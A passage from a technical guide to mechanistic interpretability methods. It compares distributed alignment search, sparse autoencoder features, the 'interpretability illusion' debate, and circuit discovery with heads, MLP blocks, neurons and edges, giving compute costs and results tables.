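6. On pairs not used in training, count how often the patched model gives the counterfactual answer. This fraction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

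The first $k$ rows of $R$ are the columns of $P$, so step 4 is the projection formula in another form.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that determines whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). In the first layer, the best subspaces reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. In the second and third layers, DAS reached at most 67% and 53%, with chance at 50%. DAS therefore finds little when it is applied at the wrong site.

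An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, 256 of 768 dimensions seemed to encode, with 100% accuracy, whether one word implies another. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word, so the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

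### The training budget

Training takes many steps at every site. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a typical setup that trains a one-dimensional subspace at each candidate layer and token position, using five passes through the data and batches of 32 pairs. With 3,200 pairs, that makes 500 gradient steps per site.

GPT-2 small has 180 layer-position sites on the IOI prompt, so training at all of them takes 90,000 steps. Training at only five takes 2,500. The table counts each pair in a batch as three forward passes, and its total for the narrowed search includes the sweep of all 180 sites on 100 pairs used to choose the five.

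| | GPT-2 small | Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-position sites | 180 | 600 |
| Gradient steps at every site | 90,000 | 300,000 |
| Forward passes, every site | 8.64 million (5 minutes) | 28.8 million (19 hours) |
| Forward passes, sweep and 5 sites | 258,200 (10 seconds) | 300,200 (12 minutes) |

The times assume the same fully used GPU as before and exclude the computation needed to keep $R$ a rotation. Trying eight subspace sizes with three random starts each multiplies the training time by 24, to 19 days for all sites in Granite or about 4 hours for five. As with ordinary patching, the first ten positions of the IOI pair can be skipped.

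In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) measured the savings on Gemma-2-2B, using multiple-choice questions. They swapped the whole final-token activation at each of 26 layers and looked for the layers where the changes in output best matched the hypothesised program's predictions. After testing the top candidates on separate pairs, they trained DAS only in the best layer for each variable. This took 25 minutes instead of 510, and average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the variable for the right option's position, where accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.1%.

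Boundless DAS, an extension of DAS from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and copies the coordinate in that proportion. As *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains, training gradually moves each weight to 0 or 1. One run therefore replaces a separate run for every size. For a 4,096-dimensional vector, those separate runs could number in the thousands, though trying only powers of two takes 12.

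The learned subspace can be large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS with 1,024 training pairs to look for the carried digit in addition. In two versions of a model, the subspaces found filled 52% and 51% of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and neither worked reliably on new problems. A subspace of that size has over four million free parameters, so it can easily fit a thousand pairs without capturing the variable.

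HyperDAS learns where to intervene. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), it replaces the brute-force search over locations with a hypernetwork, a second network that sets up the intervention. The experimenter then doesn't need separate training runs for each site, but does have to train the hypernetwork, and a more flexible search has more ways to fit the training pairs by accident.

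### What narrowing can miss

A sweep that patches whole vectors misses a site when the features there cancel out, as they can in a head with several roles. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found a possible case in GPT-2 small in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They looked for the right name in the combined output of a layer's attention heads, before the model mixes the heads together. Patching the whole vector never produced the counterfactual answer, while patching along a learned direction produced it 13% of the time.

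The chosen site can also be too narrow. Wu and colleagues also trained one direction to carry the position of the repeated name. It reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 48% in that layer's attention output, but 0% in each individual head of the layer. Even the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. These low scores are partly due to using accuracy as the metric. Still, if a variable is spread over several heads, it is better to train on their combined output.

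An experimenter can check whether the sweep rejected useful sites by training a direction at each of five randomly chosen rejected sites, which takes another 2,500 steps in total. If a learned direction works at one of them, the sweep may have missed a real effect, but the training may also have created the effect.

### Ready-made directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder supplies a finite list of directions. It approximates an activation as

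$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i \ge 0$ says how strongly that feature is present. The list usually has many more directions than the vector has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any one token.

This sparsity makes the list much easier to search. If each site in Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features, about seven times the 2,304 dimensions of its residual stream, then 26 layers and 15 positions give 6.4 million feature-position units. But patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts changes nothing. If 50 features are active at each site on each prompt, that leaves at most 100 features per site to test, or 39,000 in total.

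Gradients can rank these the same way as other units, by multiplying the change in $f_i$ by the slope of the metric along $d_i$.

Marks and colleagues used scores of this kind to build sparse feature circuits, in which the units are features instead of heads or neurons. They also developed the version of integrated gradients that moves one layer's activations at a time. The highest-scoring features still need verification. The autoencoder's reconstruction error should also count as a unit. If patching it has a large effect, the list of features is missing directions that matter.

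### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare learned and ready-made directions in the second track of their benchmark, *MIB*, where the task is to find the features that carry one variable of a hypothesised program. For the ready-made directions, they train a mask that selects which ones to swap. "Coordinates" are the individual numbers in the activation vector, and principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

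| Method | Answer letter, Gemma-2-2B | Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 8B | City's continent, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (100) | 79 (96) | 52 (66) | 75 (84) |
| Mask over coordinates | 89 (100) | 56 (76) | 52 (64) | 63 (65) |
| Mask over principal components | 63 (79) | 55 (74) | 47 (61) | 63 (65) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 76 (89) | 48 (57) | 41 (60) | 64 (70) |
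| Whole vector | 62 (100) | 43 (69) | 35 (46) | 48 (64) |

For the answer letter, patching the whole vector at the best layer gives 100%, so there is no reason to train a subspace. DAS helps most when the patch has to change one variable without changing others, as with the position of the answer. No method found the carried digit in Gemma-2-2B, where DAS scored 37% at its best layer and patching the whole vector scored 36%. The hypothesised program may be wrong for that model.

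Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than ordinary coordinates. On the same multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues later found autoencoder features slightly better, at 75.6% compared with 72.5% for coordinates. Principal components reached 85.7% after only 15 minutes of training, so they seem worth trying before a full DAS search.

### A direction that creates its own effect

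Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned direction can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This requires two directions at one site:

- a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output;
- a *dormant* direction, which can influence the output but has the same value on both prompts.

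Suppose the source and destination activations differ by (1, 0) and the metric equals the second coordinate. Then the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

| What the experimenter patches | Change in the activation | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (½, ½) | ½ |
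| Direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (½, −½) | −½ |

The diagonal patch takes the difference in the first coordinate and writes half of it into the second coordinate, which never changes in a normal run. Because DAS scores directions by whether they produce the counterfactual answer, it will select the diagonal.

MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both to carry the position of the names in IOI. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference. At 100%, the model gives both names equal logits, and above that it gives the wrong name the higher logit.

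| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole vector slightly helps the right answer. Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected from the output, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, and the direction kept nearly all of its effect. They tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular prompts doesn't explain the result. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

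Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that exchange a signal. Searching with DAS at every MLP could therefore return many sites that only seem to carry the variable.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' toy network, whose hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries the signal, yet removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so when $x$ changes from 1 to 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

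This figure depends on the length of the patching vector. Wu and colleagues remove part of a unit vector and patch along the shortened vector that remains. The projection formula requires a unit vector, and restoring the length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the drop larger, but here it removes the drop. The same happens with the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory. Both results occur because this network's output depends on only one direction, and both tests end up patching along it. With the length restored, the test doesn't wrongly reject the faithful direction, but it can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

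Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are only partly successful. The MLP direction had a large effect for one MLP, even though it flipped the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. It reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, or about 1.6 logits from a typical difference of 3.5. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would flip the answer.

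The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is stronger. There, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair may simply insert the source prompt's answer and may not work for any other fact.

For planning a search, the choice of word matters less than what the patch measures. Even if the MLP direction reveals something about the network's geometry, the −8% result shows that the unmodified network doesn't use this MLP to pass on the position of the names.

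### Telling a hidden effect from an artefact

Patching the whole vector at the same site is the first test to run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that when the change is small, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A direction can therefore exceed the whole vector only if the rest of the vector pushes the other way. For one prompt pair, with activation change $\delta$ and gradient $g$, the largest effect of any single direction is approximately

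$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g^{\top}\delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\big).$$

In the two-dimensional example, $g^{\top}\delta$ is 0 and both lengths are 1, which gives the effect of ½ in the table.

Across 78 tasks and six models of up to a billion parameters, patching a direction learned with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Most of the excess comes from the training objective, since cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained each direction to match the whole vector's effect, the directions' effects ended up close to it. But a valid direction can also have a larger effect than the whole vector. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector.

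The harder case is a site where patching the whole vector has no effect but patching a direction within it does. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 of these sites, even after allowing for effects that appear only when the experimenter also patches one other region of the sentence. Most effects of the learned directions at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire prompt.

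Two real features whose effects cancel would produce the same result. Suppose the activation changes by (1, 1) and the metric is the first coordinate minus the second. Patching the whole vector has no effect, but patching each coordinate separately has effects of +1 and −1. To distinguish this from a dormant pathway, the experimenter can write source prompts that change only one of the suspected features, as Wang and colleagues did to separate the token and position signals. Patching the whole vector from these prompts will have an effect of +1 or −1 if the features are real, and no effect if the pathway is dormant.

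Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a version of this check on subject-verb agreement, at the last state before the output. The original prompt pairs differed in both the subject noun and its number, so the change of noun might have cancelled part of the effect of patching the whole vector. When the pairs differed only in number, patching the DAS subspace still had a larger effect than patching the whole vector in all 84 combinations of model and task, so cancellation by the noun can't explain the difference.

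Several other tests help to decide doubtful cases:

- At an MLP, remove the disconnected part of the direction, rescale the rest to unit length, and patch again. A large drop suggests a dormant pathway. Despite its failure in the toy network, this test is informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP can write in 768 directions instead of one.
- Hold all later attention patterns at their values from the destination run. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, this removed 58% of the learned directions' excess but kept 90% of the whole vectors' effect. It shows whether a direction works by redirecting attention, which a real feature can also do.
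- Repeat the training on a model with random weights, or compare the learned subspace with random subspaces of the same size, as *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) does. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could manipulate an untrained network once its hidden layer was much larger than its input.
- Find out which earlier components write to the direction. Makelov and colleagues traced their residual-stream direction to the heads in layers 7 and 8 that already had a known role in IOI.

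All of these comparisons should use the logit difference, since accuracy can't show that a direction has a larger effect than the whole vector when patching the whole vector changes every answer. Comparing a direction with the whole vector, including the check on other regions and the run with fixed attention, takes at most five patched runs per test pair. For five sites and 100 pairs, that is at most 2,500 runs, or about 1% of the compute used to train the directions.

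## The same behaviour searched at two unit sizes

A study can show how the choice of unit affects a result only if it varies the unit and keeps the model, task and scoring method fixed. The few studies that do this find important units at every size, but the larger units recur across examples of a task, while the smaller ones are more specific to that task.

### Heads and MLP blocks compared with neurons

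Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The coarse search divided each model into heads and whole MLP blocks, which gave 234 to 1,188 units. The fine search left out attention and used the 229,376 to 350,208 hidden units in each model's MLPs.

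1. Score every unit on each of 1,000 examples, using either EAP-IG with a path through the token encodings or RelP.
2. On each example, keep the top 10% of units as that example's circuit.
3. Define the task circuit as all units that appear in at least half of the per-example circuits.
4. Set the task circuit's activations to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.

A circuit is *consistent* if the same units recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani measure consistency as reuse, the average share of a per-example circuit that belongs to the task circuit. A circuit is *specific* if removing it lowers accuracy on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. The specificity gap is the difference between those two drops, averaged over the other five tasks' circuits.

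| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, activations set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, activations set to their mean | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |
| Extra loss compared with removing random units, as a share of normal accuracy | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

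Removing the addition circuit found with EAP-IG hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the science-question circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, except on IOI, where removing the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

### How much the 10% cut-off explains

Much of the coarse result may come from the choice of a top-10% cutoff. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 units. MLP blocks usually scored higher than heads, and on average they filled at least 20 of the 24 places on every task. If they filled all 24, any two sets would share at least 22 blocks (92%), which would guarantee high reuse and heavy overlap between tasks.

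Ranking heads and MLP blocks together favours the MLP blocks because each one is scored for the combined effect of its 9,216 neurons. Ranking them separately would be more informative.

The removals also differ greatly in size. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the coarse circuit removes 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, which contain 92% of the model's MLP neurons. The average neuron circuit has 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total. If losing nearly all the MLPs reduces every task to chance, then every circuit does the same damage and the specificity gap must be close to zero. The control for random damage also fails here, because it needs 24 MLP blocks from outside the circuit and only two are left.

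The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, RelP's circuits contain at most half of the MLP blocks, and the specificity gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuits usually contain more than half, and the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Five models are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that coarse circuits would look more specific if they left more of the MLPs in place.

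Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero changed little, as the table shows. This addresses the concern that zero is an unnatural value for an activation, but it can't show whether the circuits were too large, because it removes the same units. Varying the cut-off is a more relevant test of circuit size. At 1% instead of 10%, the coarse circuit for addition was specific in most models, but from 5% upwards, coarse circuits were mostly unspecific. With EAP-IG, the gap for neurons shrank as circuits grew, from 29.4 points at 10% to 18.1 at 30%.

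The cut-off also affects the neurons' low reuse. In Llama-3.2-3B, 10% of the neurons is about 22,900, probably far more than matter on one example, and the ranking of the unimportant ones will vary between examples. The task circuit for addition has 916 neurons, so reuse can be at most 916 / 22,900, or 4%. With a 1% cut-off, each example keeps about 2,290 neurons and the task circuit has 304. Each of those 304 appears in at least half of the examples, so reuse is at least 6.6%. A stricter cut-off therefore raises reuse for addition, but neurons recurred far less than heads and MLP blocks at every cut-off that Li and Subramani tried, so that difference is probably real.

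The two scoring methods also select largely different units, which is another reason for caution. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had a Jaccard overlap (shared units divided by all units in either circuit) of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's coarse circuits for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56. These circuits come from gradient estimates that nobody checked by patching each unit, so estimation error may explain some of the difference between the methods. Both methods do show the same contrast between coarse and fine units.

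### What the recurring units do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units belonged to all six coarse circuits under EAP-IG: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start marker. Another attended strongly to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI prompts, so it seems to retrieve whatever information is relevant to the task. Units like these can be necessary for a task without explaining how it differs from other tasks.

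Some coarse units matter much more to one task than to others. When Li and Subramani removed only the units that were in addition's circuit and not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. For each of the other five tasks, removing the units exclusive to that task hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself.

They also repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. A task lost 28.3% more of its normal accuracy when they removed its own feature circuit than when they removed another task's. This difference was 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks.

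The feature circuits contained about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits, but much of that difference comes from how the cut-offs were set. The cut-off for features was 10% of those whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, or about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. The cut-off for neurons was 10% of all neurons, or about 24,000.

On IOI, where reuse was low, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But when each example's own top features were removed, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that determine the name vary between examples. A search that averages fine units over many names could therefore keep the template features and discard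 those that produce the answer.

### Training masks for every size at once

The studies so far choose a unit size and then rank the units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* lets the training decide how finely to divide each part of the model. Every unit has a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and its output during training is

$$m\,h_{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,h_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

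A layer of GPT-2 small has masks for its two blocks, its 12 heads, 768 attention coordinates, 3,072 MLP hidden units and 768 MLP output coordinates. That is 4,622 per layer, which accounts for all but one of the method's 55,465 trained parameters. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}) + \lambda \sum_i \Pr(m_i \neq 0).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ penalises the circuit if the right answer doesn't beat the wrong one by a set margin. The last term penalises every mask that is still on. The researchers rescale this penalty for each unit size so that the thousands of neuron masks don't outweigh the two block masks.

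The table gives the resulting GPT-2 small circuits. In the pronoun task, the model has to match "he" or "she" to a name.

| Task | Heads kept | MLP blocks kept | Hidden units kept | Share kept inside the kept blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 9,735 of 36,864 | 53% | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | 32 of 144 | 3 of 12 | 3,291 of 36,864 | 36% | 98.4% |
| Later year | 9 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 3,366 of 36,864 | 18% | 99.2% |

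A search that stopped at MLP blocks would keep 18,432 hidden units for the year task, over five times as many as the circuit needs. On IOI, it would keep about twice as many as needed. Searching with large units therefore overestimates circuit size by very different amounts, even for simple tasks in the same model.

Training on IOI took 500 epochs on 200 examples. Each example takes three forward passes (one through the original model, one on the corrupted prompt and one through the circuit) and a backward pass, which together use about as much compute as five forward passes. The whole run therefore takes the equivalent of about 500,000 forward passes. Patching all 36,864 hidden units one at a time on 200 pairs would take 7.4 million, and scoring them with gradients would take the equivalent of 800.

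In the researchers' comparison, training took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory. Edge Pruning, which trains masks on edges, took 46 minutes and 33 GB. Edge attribution patching took only 21 seconds but used 73 GB, because the researchers loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Smaller batches would use less memory, so the 73 GB figure isn't evidence that gradient scoring needs more memory than mask training.

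These circuits are smaller than those from other methods, but they don't always match the full model more closely. On IOI, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning. Its logit difference was 5.01, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the intact model on similar prompts. The margin term may be responsible, since it rewards a clear preference for the right answer.

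### What the parent rule can hide

After training, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* rounds each mask to 0 or 1. If a block's mask is off, the method also turns off the masks of all heads and neurons inside it. Unlike a coarse-to-fine descent, the method has the advantage of not having to choose layers before evaluating heads, but it can still lose an important unit along with its block.

In the earlier example of a layer with two opposing heads, switching off the whole block changes the logit difference by only 0.1 and removes the penalty on every mask inside it. Once the block's mask is near zero, its heads hardly affect the output, so training does little to raise their masks again.

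In the IOI circuit, the rule removed all the attention heads in six layers, including head 8.6, which acts on the name movers' queries. The smaller circuit still gets 95.8% of the prompts right, so it evidently works without head 8.6. The remaining units are enough for the task, but the removal of a unit doesn't show that it has no effect in the full model. An experimenter can look for important units that the rule removed by patching the 72 heads in the six discarded attention blocks, which takes 72 runs per prompt pair.

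Five training runs, each starting from a different random mask, produced nearly the same IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. The runs all used the same task data, so their agreement shows that the training is stable, but not that the same neurons matter on every example.

### Judging a circuit by components or by edges

A search can also select units of one size while the evaluation uses another. In the comparison above, an MLP block counted as part of an edge-based circuit if at least one of its connections survived. By that standard, Edge Pruning removed no MLP blocks on any of the three tasks, although it removed over 94% of the edges.

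*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how much this can distort a result. The researchers used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and must produce the target. They built four versions of the task from tokens of different frequencies, and a fifth with tokens sampled by frequency. Three runs on each version for each model gave 75 circuits.

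They evaluated the edges common to all five versions in two ways:

- Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges and corrupts all others.
- Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge.

In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level. The difference was smaller in smaller models, down to 0.22 in the 70-million-parameter one. The difference can get so large because source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any one of them is selected. A head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4B has 392 outgoing edges in this graph, one to each of the 17 components in the 23 later layers and one to the output, so selecting one edge keeps the other 391. A study that selects edges but evaluates whole components can therefore report near-perfect accuracy for a circuit whose selected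 edges perform poorly on their own.

### Different edges for the same computation

At the edge level, the circuits differed a lot even between runs on the same version of the task. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs. But a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's data as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. The edges that ACDC selected for only one version of the task also helped on the other versions. Adding them to the common edges raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 0.756 on the version they came from and by 0.733 on the others.

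This is probably because ACDC keeps only one of several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps. Requiring an edge to appear for every version is then too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five versions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges found for at least three versions made up for at least 99% of the shortfall.

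To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate tests confirmed that the two rules used different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules had a Jaccard overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule.

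Li and Subramani measured how many neurons two examples share, but not whether the neurons found on one example also work for another. Low reuse could mean that examples use different neurons for different content, as the IOI features suggest, or that many neurons are interchangeable. Running a second example with only the first example's circuit intact and everything else corrupted would help distinguish these explanations.

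Repeating an edge search can take a lot of compute. The copying study's extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours, mostly on models that are small by current standards.

### One toolkit, two unit sizes

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, which lets users switch the same search from heads and MLP blocks to neurons by changing one setting. They say neuron-level discovery needs more computing resources, but with gradient methods the extra work should mainly be storing and sorting more numbers. ACDC runs only at the coarser size in their toolkit because it selects edges between whole components.

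Their results show how much the evaluation method can affect such a comparison. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuit of heads and MLP blocks scored 1.00 when they replaced everything outside it with values from the corrupted prompt, but 0.35 when they replaced it with zeros. Some circuits in their neuron-level tests scored below zero, meaning the isolated circuit did worse than the full model does on the corrupted prompt. If one study tests heads using corrupted values and another tests neurons using zeros, the difference between their scores may have nothing to do with the units.

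Mixing heads and MLP blocks in one ranking caused trouble here as well. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9 of the top 15 units found by EAP-IG were heads from the best-known part of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts, put 12 MLP blocks in its top 15 and none of those heads. Its circuit still scored 0.89 with corrupted values and 1.00 with zeros. Seth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a circuit's units alongside its scores.

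### Where to stop

An experimenter can reasonably stop the search at attention heads when the question is how a model moves information between tokens and the answer should hold for most examples of a task. Before calling the heads specific to the task, the experimenter should check how removing them affects performance on a few unrelated tasks. In Li and Subramani's design, testing six circuits on six tasks with 200 examples each takes 7,200 forward passes per model. Scoring the units with five-step EAP-IG on 1,000 examples of each task takes the equivalent of about 102,000 forward passes, so the check adds about 7% to the compute for scoring.

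Whole MLP blocks are too coarse to be the final unit of a search. They dominate the shared part of the coarse circuits, and the mask-training results show that a kept block may need between a fifth and half of its hidden units. The earlier advice to split an MLP only if it seems to do several unrelated things is therefore too lenient for claims about a particular task. It is better to assume that a kept MLP block does several things and to score its neurons, which takes no extra passes if the search has already used gradients.

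For neurons and features, the set of prompts matters as much as the threshold. An experimenter who wants to know how the model picks the name in IOI could hold the names fixed and vary the sentence, then repeat this with other names. Storing the scores for each example, not only their average, lets the experimenter calculate reuse without running the model again. If reuse is low, the average may reflect the template more than the answer.

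Searching over edges is worthwhile when the claim is about a route, for example that one head influences the answer through another head's queries. The evaluation should then keep only the selected edges, and the search should be run several times so that the final circuit contains the edges found in most runs. If the claim is only that certain heads matter, searching over edges adds compute and instability without strengthening the claim.
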